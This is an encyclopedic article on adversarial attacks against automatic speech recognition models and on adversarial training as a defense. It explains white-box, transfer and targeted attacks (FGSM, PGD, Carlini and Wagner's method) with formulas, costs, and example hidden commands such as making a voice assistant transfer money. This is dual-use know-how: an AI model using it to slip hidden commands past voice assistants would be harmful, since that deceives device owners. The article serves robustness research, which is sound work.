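# Adversarial training of automatic speech recognition models

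## How speech recognizers work and what it means to attack or defend one

Adversarial training of automatic speech recognition models is a method for making speech-to-text software resist audio altered to mislead it. Voice assistants and dictation programs use these models, also called recognizers, to turn recorded waveforms into text. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used full access to a recognizer to compute faint sounds that, when added to recordings of speech, made it output any sentence they chose. A person listening still hears the original words.

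A recording altered in this way is an adversarial example. The added sound is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as adding sound below a certain loudness. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct transcripts, and recomputes the examples as the recognizer changes. Whether it works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows and how the experimenter counts errors.

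### From waveform to text

A typical recording for speech recognition has 16,000 samples a second, each measuring the air pressure at one instant. Many recognizers first convert these samples into a record of which frequencies are present when. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's recognizer, does this. Whisper measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does, and Whisper records the logarithm of each energy. One second of sound becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network called the encoder turns these columns into a sequence of vectors. Recognizers differ mainly in how they turn such a sequence into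 words.

At each time step, a recognizer trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs a probability for each character and for an extra "blank" symbol. To produce the text, the software merges runs of the same character and then deletes the blanks. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of "see" spelled over ten steps: s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. The blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. Many such spellings collapse to the same text, and the training loss adds up their probabilities. Once the encoder has processed the audio, CTC treats the output at each step as independent of the others, which makes it fast. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) presents a CTC recognizer that was the fastest on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, on 4 September 2026.

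An attention encoder-decoder writes its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token the decoder computes a weight for every encoder vector, a measure of how relevant that stretch of audio is to what comes next, and takes the weighted sum. The probability of the token depends on this sum and on all the tokens so far; an end-of-sentence token stops the process. Whisper works this way, with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Since each token feeds into the next, one wrong token can drag later ones with it. Some newer recognizers use a large language model as the decoder. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, whose figures run to March 2026, count 32 open models with an ordinary transformer decoder, 12 with a language model and 26 with CTC. Another eight use transducers, relatives of CTC that also take account of the text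 written so far. (A few models fall under two headings.)

Hybrid recognizers, the older design, represent speech as a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that each stand for a piece of a speech sound. A neural network estimates the state for every frame of audio. A pronunciation dictionary links sounds to words, a separately trained language model scores word sequences, and a search program combines these to find the likeliest sentence. Hybrids could still beat newer designs in 2019, when *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* reported one that made 15% fewer word errors than an attention model on clean audiobook speech and 40% fewer on harder recordings. The later survey by Prabhavalkar and colleagues cites integrated neural recognizers that beat the best hybrids on the same tests. Hybrids still matter for the study of defenses because Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) used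 one for their experiments in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and speech researchers use much the same categories. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the recognizer outputs a sentence the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attack as successful only when the output matched the chosen sentence exactly.

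Targeted attacks are the greater threat to voice assistants, because an assistant acts on its transcript. In Carlini and Wagner's example, an untargeted perturbation might turn "test sentence" into "test sentense", which gains the attacker almost nothing. Even if a command is badly garbled, the assistant will usually do nothing and the owner will try again. A targeted perturbation lets the attacker give commands as if they were the owner, so the assistant may unlock a door or move money while everyone in the room hears an innocent remark. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical version, in which a patient asks for help but is transcribed as saying that all is well.

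The ranking is less clear where the transcript is itself the product, because a ruined transcript is then harmful in itself. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies untargeted attacks and lists large transcription services among the applications at risk.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each audio sample would affect the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but can try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on one model and playing it to another. Nafez and colleagues tried this on public models that had been further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech. Perturbations computed on the original public models, without querying the retrained ones, raised the average number of word errors from 16.4 to 92.6 per hundred words spoken, so keeping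 the retrained weights secret gave very little protection.

An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. If a defender places a noise-removing network in front of the recognizer, the attacker computes gradients through both networks, as Joshi and colleagues did against their own defenses. Nafez and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows only the public model and the defender's training recipe, not the private model's weights. This attacker follows the recipe on other data to build a stand-in for the private model, then attacks the private model with perturbations computed on the stand-in.

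### Scoring a transcript against two references

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recognizer's output with a reference text and counts the fewest changes that account for the difference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. Srivastav and colleagues list 5.4% as the best average WER on ordinary short English recordings, and 7.4% for Whisper Large v3.

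Under a targeted attack, WER has two sensible reference transcripts. Ground-truth WER compares the output with what the speaker said, and target WER compares it with what the attacker wanted. A defender wants the first to be low and the second to be high. Suppose someone says "Please read me the morning news" (six words) and the attacker wants "Transfer $1000 from my account" (five words), the target phrase in an example from Joshi and colleagues. Four possible outputs score as follows.

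| Output under attack | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer $1000 from my account | 6/6 = 100% | 0/5 = 0% |
| Transfer a sand from my account | 6/6 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Peas red knee the warning mews | 5/6 = 83% | 6/5 = 120% |
| Please read me morning news | 1/6 = 17% | 5/5 = 100% |

The output with "a sand" is the near miss in Joshi and colleagues' example. A defense might instead change the output from the attacker's exact sentence to "Peas red knee the warning mews". Target WER would rise from 0% to 120%, and no money would be moved. But ground-truth WER would fall only from 100% to 83%, and the owner would still have a useless transcript. Judged by target WER alone, this defense would look slightly better than one that recovers nearly the whole sentence.

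This gap appeared when Joshi and colleagues ran a strong targeted attack on 100 audiobook recordings. Their undefended recognizer had a ground-truth WER of 97.8% and a target WER of 40.7%. After further training on attacks, and with a little random noise added to the input, the ground-truth WER fell to 68.8% and the target WER rose to 91.1%. The transcripts now had little in common with the attacker's sentences, but they still contained about 69 errors for every hundred words spoken.

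Target WER can also be high when an attack succeeds. If the recognizer wrote "Transfer one thousand dollars from my account", the attacker would have won, but a literal count gives 3/5 = 60%, a higher error than for the harmless "a sand". Evaluators reduce this problem by standardizing numbers, spelling and punctuation before they count errors. Even without an attacker, Radford and colleagues saw WER drop by up to 50 percent on several datasets from such clean-up alone. A small difference in WER between two papers may therefore come from the text processing.

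### Computing the perturbation

Training a recognizer means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability. An attacker can use the same calculus with the roles switched, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the audio. Write x for the waveform, y for the correct transcript, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, and let the budget allow each sample to change by at most ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

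$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each sample, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every sample by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, which is 16,000 for one second of audio at 16 kHz, even though no input changes by more than ε.

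A recognizer is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it after each of many smaller steps of size α:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_t, y))\big)$$

The clip operation keeps the change to each sample within ±ε. PGD-7 takes seven steps, while FGSM takes one step with α = ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen sentence and the plus sign with a minus sign, so each step lowers the loss on that sentence.

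The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on the number of steps. Joshi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on their undefended recognizer with ε fixed at 0.01. Ground-truth WER was 4.5% on clean audio, 11.6% under FGSM, 63.6% under PGD-7 and 97.8% under PGD-500. With one step or seven, target WER never fell below 90%, so the attacker spoiled transcripts without getting the chosen sentence. Only the 500-step attack brought the output anywhere near the target. A defense tested only against PGD-7 has therefore hardly been tested against targeted attacks.

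### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into a single formula, which has since become the usual definition of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

S is now the perturbation budget, and the expectation is an average over recordings and their transcripts. For each recording, the inner step searches within the budget for the perturbation that most raises the loss, usually with PGD. The outer step adds that perturbation to the recording and updates the weights to lower the loss, using the correct transcript as the target. The process then repeats with new recordings and new perturbations, because the old perturbations were computed for the previous weights. With PGD-7, each update needs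 seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

In this form the inner step is an untargeted attack, but it is still relevant to voice assistants, where the threat is a targeted one. If no perturbation within the budget could make a recognizer depart from the correct transcript, none could make it output the attacker's sentence either.

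Training on random noise of the same size works much worse than training on the examples the inner search finds. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Two versions trained on random noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a hard training example.

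A low value of the full objective would be a guarantee against every perturbation in the budget, since the inner maximum covers them all. In practice, PGD finds a high point of the loss that is not provably the highest. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a much worse perturbation. That evidence comes from small image classifiers, and even there the defense was partial. Their network for CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack. The objective also gives no guarantee about perturbations outside S, so the choice of budget determines which perturbations the model is trained to resist.

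### Other meanings of "adversarial training"

Speech papers also use "adversarial training" for methods that involve no attacker. *Adversarial Training of End-to-End Speech Recognition Using a Criticizing Language Model* (Liu, Lee and Lee, 2018) trains a recognizer against a discriminator, a second network that learns to give high scores to real text and low scores to the recognizer's transcripts. The two networks train in turns, and the recognizer learns both to match the correct transcripts and to raise its score. The discriminator needs only text, so the method can use text that has no matching audio. Word error rate on clean speech fell from 21.7% to 20.1% without extra text, and to 18.7% with the transcripts of a further 860 hours of speech.

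Another method trains the recognizer against a classifier attached to its internal features. The classifier learns to identify the speaker or the recording environment, such as a car or a studio, while the encoder is trained to increase the classifier's error. This is meant to produce features that retain information about the words but not about the speaker or the room, so that the recognizer works better on new voices and microphones. Neither method searches for a harmful change to the waveform, so a lower WER from either is not evidence that the recognizer resists attacks.

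## What it costs to attack a speech recognizer

A targeted attack on a speech recognizer has to change a whole sentence, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to change one label. A single wrong word can make the attacker's intended command fail. The attacker therefore has to lower a loss that covers many outputs at once, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps. Adversarial training runs an attack on every training recording, so the number of steps per attack largely determines how much computation the training needs.

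### How CTC scores a sentence

Write $y^t_k$ for the probability that a CTC recognizer gives symbol k, a character or the blank, at frame t of a recording with T frames. An alignment π picks one symbol for each frame, and its probability is the product of theirs. If Π(p) is the set of alignments that collapse to the text p, the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their summed probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} y^t_{\pi_t}$$

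Two frames and two letters are enough to show how this works.

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Three alignments collapse to "A": A then A (probability 0.02), A then blank (0.03), and blank then A (0.04). The text "A" therefore has probability 0.09. For "B", the corresponding sum is 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. The remaining 0.25 is split among "BA" (0.14), the empty text (0.06) and "AB" (0.05). The recognizer outputs "B". The loss is 0.42 for "B" and 2.41 for "A".

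An attacker who wants "A" has to move probability away from B. Say the perturbation shifts 0.5 from B to A in frame 1 and leaves frame 2 alone. "A" now has probability 0.34, "AB" 0.30 and "B" 0.26, so "A" is the likeliest text. That may still not be enough. No recognizer can search through every possible text, and the simplest shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the likeliest symbol in each frame and collapses the result. Here it reads A, then B, and outputs "AB". The attacker must change frame 2 as well, for example by shifting 0.15 from B to the blank. (Beam search, a more careful shortcut, keeps several candidate alignments in play and picks the likeliest text among them.)

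For each symbol in each frame, the gradient depends on the difference between the recognizer's probability for that symbol and the share of the target's probability that comes from alignments using it. In frame 1, alignments using A account for 0.05 of the target's 0.09, or 56%, and those using the blank account for the other 44%. The recognizer gives A only 10% and the blank 20%, so the first step raises both and lowers B. Only later steps settle on one alignment. In a real recording, the attacker cannot set frames separately, because each audio sample influences several of them.

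Computing the sum is cheap, even though the number of alignments is enormous. DeepSpeech, the recognizer that Carlini and Wagner attacked, has 50 frames a second. A ten-letter text with no doubled letters has about four quadrillion alignments over one second of audio. To avoid listing them, the software writes the text with a blank before, between and after its letters, and calls the symbol at position s of this longer string $\ell_s$. It then tracks $\alpha_t(s)$, the total probability of all the ways to have reached position s by frame t:

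$$\alpha_t(s) = y^t_{\ell_s}\big[\alpha_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-2)\big]$$

The last term, which skips a blank, is included only when $\ell_s$ is a letter different from the letter before it. For the text "A", the probabilities after frame 1 are 0.2 for the opening blank and 0.1 for the letter. After frame 2, they are 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.06 for the letter and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the closing blank, which add up to 0.09, as before. The ten-letter text needs about a thousand such numbers. Nearly all the computation in an attack comes from repeatedly running the network forward and backward.

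### The first attack with arbitrary sentences

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. They computed gradients all the way back to the waveform, through the network and the conversion to frequencies, and minimized

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \, L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, p)$$

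while keeping the peak of the perturbation below a limit. The constant c sets how much the target sentence p matters relative to quietness. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit and carried on, for at most 5,000 steps.

Every attack succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 decibels (dB), meaning the largest sample of the perturbation was about 1/35 the size of the largest sample of the speech. One adversarial example took about an hour to generate on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Generating ten at a time reduced this to a few minutes each. Some of the 5,000 steps were spent making the perturbation quieter after the sentence had already appeared, so a louder attack can take less time.

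Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM, which takes one large step, was not enough for their attack. They compared its direction with that of a successful perturbation. FGSM lowered the CTC loss faster at first, but the loss soon leveled off far above what the attack needed. They attribute this to the conversion to frequencies and the many recurrent layers, which make the output a strongly nonlinear function of the waveform. FGSM could still spoil a transcript, as it did in later experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

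In the plotted example, the recognizer output the target sentence only once the loss was below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Such a low probability can be enough because the sentence only has to be more probable than each alternative transcription, and the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of them.

Longer target transcriptions required more distortion, about 0.1 dB for each additional character. Making the recognizer transcribe classical music as speech took 20,000 steps and a mean distortion of −20 dB. Making it output nothing was easier than making it output any sentence, and the distortion was below −45 dB.

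Carlini and Wagner then looked for a loss that wastes less effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still rewards making the A more A-like, although only the X needs to change. Their alternative fixes one alignment π and penalizes a frame only while some other symbol beats the required one:

$$\ell_t = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq \pi_t} y^t_k - y^t_{\pi_t},\; 0\Big)$$

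(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which is almost certainly a mistake, because that version would penalize the attacker for succeeding.) For the alignment "A, blank" in the two-frame example, the penalties start at 0.6 and 0.2, and the two shifts described above bring both to zero. The probability of "A" is then only 0.43, so an attack that minimizes the CTC loss would keep trying to raise it.

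The new loss needs a target alignment, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the CTC attack and took the alignment it found. They then used the new loss to make the perturbation quieter, with a separate weight for each frame because some characters are harder to produce. Mean distortion fell to −38 dB. However, the quieter perturbations are only sure to work against greedy decoding. With beam search, the output often moved toward the target without matching it.

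### Attacking a decoder that writes token by token

An attention encoder-decoder has no alignments to sum over. Its loss is the cross-entropy of each token given the audio and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\mathrm{att}}(x, p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{U} \log P(p_i \mid x,\, p_1, \ldots, p_{i-1})$$

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this loss unchanged to attack Lingvo, a recognizer of this type, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. The attack took 1,000 steps to make Lingvo output the target sentence and another 4,000 to hide the perturbation under louder sounds in the recording.

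The formula can mislead the attacker because it scores each token as if the decoder had already written the earlier target tokens, whereas in use the decoder continues from whatever it actually wrote. For a ten-token target, the average loss is 0.17 if the first token has probability 0.2 and the other nine have 0.99, and 0.22 if all ten have 0.8. The first case looks better, but the decoder will usually choose another token over one with probability 0.2, and it then continues from a wrong beginning that the attacker did not optimize for.

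This may be why Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found Whisper's first token especially hard to change with the standard attack until they doubled that token's weight in the loss. In the example, doubling the weight changes the averages to 0.30 and 0.22, so the attack now selects the case that works.

Olivier and Raj measured loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the speech relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared peaks instead, so their figures do not convert directly to SNR. In untargeted attacks of 200 steps at 40 dB, where the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the energy of the speech, the WER of the largest Whisper model rose from 1.6% to 34.1%. White noise as loud as the speech raised it to about the same level, 32.6%. Smaller Whisper models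 did worse under attack, with a WER of up to 96.1% for the smallest multilingual one. Whisper's huge and varied training set had made it good at coping with random noise, but it resisted this attack no better than a model of similar size trained only on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings.

The targeted attacks used up to 2,000 steps to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and worked on 53% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the model. The reported perturbation range is 35 to 45 dB. That fits the English-only models and the two smallest multilingual ones, but the three largest multilingual models needed louder perturbations, averaging 32.0, 29.5 and 26.6 dB. The last two averages seem inconsistent with the paper's rule that a success must exceed 30 dB. The ranking of models is rough because each was tested on only 17 recordings, but an attacker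 with the weights can clearly steer Whisper's output in most cases.

An attack needs far fewer steps when it only has to change one choice. Multilingual Whisper models select the language from a list before they transcribe, and Olivier and Raj changed that selection with 30 steps at 45 dB. WER went above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data.

### Which designs are harder to attack

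Olivier and Raj (2022) compared designs more systematically in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, running one set of attacks on seven recognizers, nearly all trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Some used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the frames in order and carry a memory forward. Others used transformers, which relate all frames to one another directly. Two models of each kind shared an encoder and differed in whether CTC or an attention decoder produced the text. The rest were versions of wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that first learns from speech without transcripts. The table gives results for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with 5,000 steps, on 100 recordings per model.

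| Recognizer | Exact successes | Target WER | Mean SNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with attention | 66% | 17.0% | 14 dB |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 4.6% | 23 dB |
| Transformer with attention | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 100% | 0% | 32 dB |

Within each pair, the attention model was harder to attack than the CTC model. Whether LSTMs or transformers were more robust depended on the attack, so a designer could not infer the result of one attack from the other. In this attack, the LSTMs were more robust, and the attacker needed much louder perturbations to get worse results. Under untargeted PGD with 100 steps, the transformers made fewer errors.

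Olivier and Raj suspect that the attention models only look more robust. An added decoder makes the network deeper, and gradients through a deep network can fail to lead an attacker to a good perturbation even when one exists. They could not explain why the ranking of LSTMs and transformers reversed.

Many recognizers combine the two designs, with a CTC output and an attention decoder on one encoder. Engineers call these hybrids too, though they have nothing to do with the older hidden Markov hybrids. The final score of a candidate text is a weighted sum:

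$$\text{score} = \lambda \, f_{\mathrm{CTC}} + (1-\lambda) \, f_{\mathrm{decoder}}$$

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, trained such models on US- and Indian-accented English and attacked them with a targeted PGD of up to 2,000 steps. They varied the weight of each part in training and in decoding. The table shows target WER, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Attack steps | CTC only | Both, equal weights | Decoder only | Trained with both, decoder only in use |
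| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 37.5% | 61.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| 2,000 | 7.1% | 20.4% | 49.8% | 63.3% |

The CTC output is easier to attack than the decoder. After 500 steps against CTC alone, the attacker was closer to the target than after 2,000 steps against the decoder alone. A model that combined the two in decoding was easier to attack than the decoder by itself. Reducing the weight of CTC from 0.7 to 0.3 in both training and decoding made the model even more vulnerable, so even a lightly weighted CTC score could override the decoder. Das and Chau point to the known tendency of CTC models to put nearly all the probability in a frame on one symbol. An attacker who controls those frames gets extreme scores that outweigh the decoder's more moderate ones.

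Keeping CTC in training but dropping it in decoding gave the best results of the four. Adding a third output that identifies the speaker's accent raised target WER after 2,000 steps slightly further, to 67.0%. But target WER was still falling at 2,000 steps in every column, so an attacker who ran more steps would have got closer. Das and Chau also had the attacker drop CTC whenever the recognizer did. An attacker with the weights could still use the CTC output to steer the shared encoder, but they did not test this.

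### Attack costs since 2018

Faster hardware has shortened each attack step, and attackers have used the time saved in different ways. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, ran untargeted attacks of 50 steps in about 10 seconds per recording, or 2.8 hours for 999 recordings on one GPU. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, computed targeted perturbations meant to still work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Each step ran the audio through more than 700 simulated rooms, and a single example took between half an hour and 11.5 hours. The number of steps grew exponentially as Protopopov demanded quieter perturbations, and he gave up after 10,000 steps and two days.

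| Attack | Goal | Steps | Time per recording | Time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | targeted | 5,000 | 1 hour | 0.7 s |
| Olivier and Raj, Whisper medium | untargeted | 200 | 2 minutes | 0.6 s |
| Olivier and Raj, Whisper medium | targeted | 2,000 | 25 minutes | 0.75 s |
| Liao and colleagues, Whisper small | untargeted | 50 | 10 seconds | 0.2 s |
| Protopopov, wav2vec 2.0 in 700 rooms | targeted | 10,000 | 2 days | 17 s |

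The times per step are only a rough guide because the hardware differs from row to row. Excluding the simulated rooms, they vary by no more than a factor of four, while the number of steps varies by a factor of a hundred. Spoiling a transcript takes seconds or minutes, and making the recognizer output an exact sentence takes closer to an hour.

An attacker can also do much of the computation in advance. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 28,500 recordings to produce untargeted perturbations directly. After training, the whole system needed only 0.6 seconds to produce a three-second perturbation, fast enough to disturb live speech. Perturbations can sometimes be reused, too. In their comparison of designs, Olivier and Raj computed targeted attacks on one wav2vec 2.0 model and played them to another built on the same pretrained encoder. Target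 WER was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, so a good part of the attacker's sentence came through without further computation. Between recognizers without such an encoder, target WER was 86% or higher.

### The bill for adversarial training

An attacker runs the attack on one recording at a time, while the defender has to run it on every recording in the training set in each epoch (one pass through the data). If every pass through the network takes the same amount of compute, as the factor of eight for PGD-7 assumes, training with K attack steps per update takes K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training.

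Measured increases in training time are somewhat smaller. Nafez and colleagues timed training with ten attack steps on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. An epoch of Whisper medium went from 0.42 to 2.91 hours, and an epoch of wav2vec 2.0 from 0.14 to 1.00 hours. Both took about seven times as long, while the rule predicts eleven times.

The likely reason is that an attack step takes less compute than a training step. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of compute and the backward pass in training takes two, one to carry gradients back through the layers and one to compute the gradients of the weights. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so each attack step takes two units instead of three. Adding ten attack steps to each training step therefore multiplies the compute by (10 × 2 + 3)/3 = 7.7, close to what Nafez and colleagues measured.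 Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which does not deal with speech, imply that an attack step takes about half as long as an ordinary training step.

The wav2vec 2.0 timings give a rough estimate for LibriSpeech. Each attack step added about 0.086 hours per epoch on 30 hours of speech. The full training set has 960 hours, or 32 times as much.

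| Attack steps per update | One LibriSpeech epoch on one RTX 4090 | Relative to ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 hours | 1 |
| 7 | 24 hours | 5 |
| 500 | 8 weeks | 310 |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 3,100 |

With the simpler K + 1 rule, seven steps would take 36 hours and 5,000 steps about two and a half years. Carlini and Wagner's own timings give a similar estimate. LibriSpeech has about 274,000 training recordings, extrapolating from the number in its 100-hour portion. At an hour per recording, one epoch of attacks would take 31 years on their card, or about three years in batches of ten.

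More hardware speeds up training only up to a point. A laboratory with a hundred such cards could finish the 5,000-step epoch in about six days if it could split the work perfectly. But the steps of one attack have to run in sequence, because each starts from the perturbation that the previous step produced. If a step takes a tenth of a second, generating the adversarial examples for each weight update takes more than eight minutes, however many cards share the batch, and training usually needs many thousands of updates.

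Defenders therefore train on short, untargeted attacks, and methods that reduce training compute mostly shorten these attacks further. Nafez and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks and compensated for the weak search by allowing larger perturbations than in testing, down to an SNR of 22 dB. They tested with 50 steps at 27 dB. Experiments are needed to determine whether resistance to such attacks carries over to a 5,000-step targeted attack.

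Adversarial training doesn't slow the recognizer down once training is over. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) lists this as an advantage over defenses that do extra work on every input, but adds that testing still takes a lot of computation, because a serious test often takes 1,000 steps or more. That amount of computation is manageable for speech. At Carlini and Wagner's speed, a 5,000-step attack on 100 recordings takes about 100 hours on one old graphics card, or roughly ten hours if the recordings are processed in batches. Saving computing time is therefore a poor reason to test against only seven steps, though it is a good reason to train against seven.

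## How loud a perturbation may be and what listeners can hear

A defender has to choose how large the training perturbations may be, as well as the number of attack steps. Ideally, the size limit would allow every change that listeners don't notice, or at least every change that leaves the words clear. The limits in common use are much simpler, and a perturbation within them can still be plainly audible.

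### Four measures of size

Audio files usually store each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Researchers often divide these numbers by 32,768 so that every sample lies between −1 and 1, and the figures below use that scale. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to sample i. The two usual norms, or measures of size, are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

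The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any sample, which is what ε limits in FGSM and PGD. The L2 norm is the square root of the perturbation's total energy. In the same notation, with x for the speech, SNR is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

The peak measure that Carlini and Wagner used is

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

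They compare peaks, following image researchers, who mostly limit the largest change to any pixel, but they concede that the measure may not be perfect. Lower numbers mean quieter perturbations. Their perturbations varied widely around a mean of −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is 18% as high as the peak of the speech.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, point out that the L2 norm grows with the length of the recording. Ten seconds of steady hiss have about three times the L2 norm of one second. The norm of the speech grows in the same way, so the SNR does not change. A limit on SNR is therefore an L2 limit adjusted to the length and loudness of each recording.

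Converting between the measures requires knowing the level of the speech. The root-mean-square (RMS) level is the square root of the average squared sample. If a perturbation changes every sample by +ε or −ε, its RMS level is ε, and the SNR for speech with RMS level r is 20 log₁₀(r/ε). The table assumes speech with an RMS level of 0.05 and a largest sample of 0.5.

| Change to every sample | In 16-bit units | L2 norm over 1 s | L2 norm over 10 s | SNR | Peak measure |
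| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.001 | 33 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 34 dB | −54 dB |
| ±0.01 | 328 | 1.3 | 4 | 14 dB | −34 dB |
| ±0.1 | 3,277 | 13 | 40 | −6 dB | −14 dB |

FGSM perturbations have exactly this form. PGD leaves some samples short of the limit, so its perturbations are a little quieter.

Joshi and colleagues used a bound of 0.01 in the attacks described earlier. On this recording, the peak measure for that bound is −34 dB, which suggests a very quiet perturbation, but the SNR is only 14 dB. The two measures differ because speech reaches its peaks only briefly, while the perturbation is at full size all the time.

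Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, had 18 people judge attacks on a model that recognizes single spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". They concluded that the conventional measures are not a reliable guide to what people hear. Earlier work had treated anything below −32 dB on the peak measure as acceptable, but the sound clips on the paper's web page include perturbations at −32 and −35 dB that are easy to hear. These attacks used one perturbation for all recordings of a word, which has to be louder than a perturbation computed for a single recording. The result discredits the −32 dB rule, but it doesn't show that every attack is audible, because Vadillo and Santana judged single-recording perturbations to be imperceptible in a preliminary trial.

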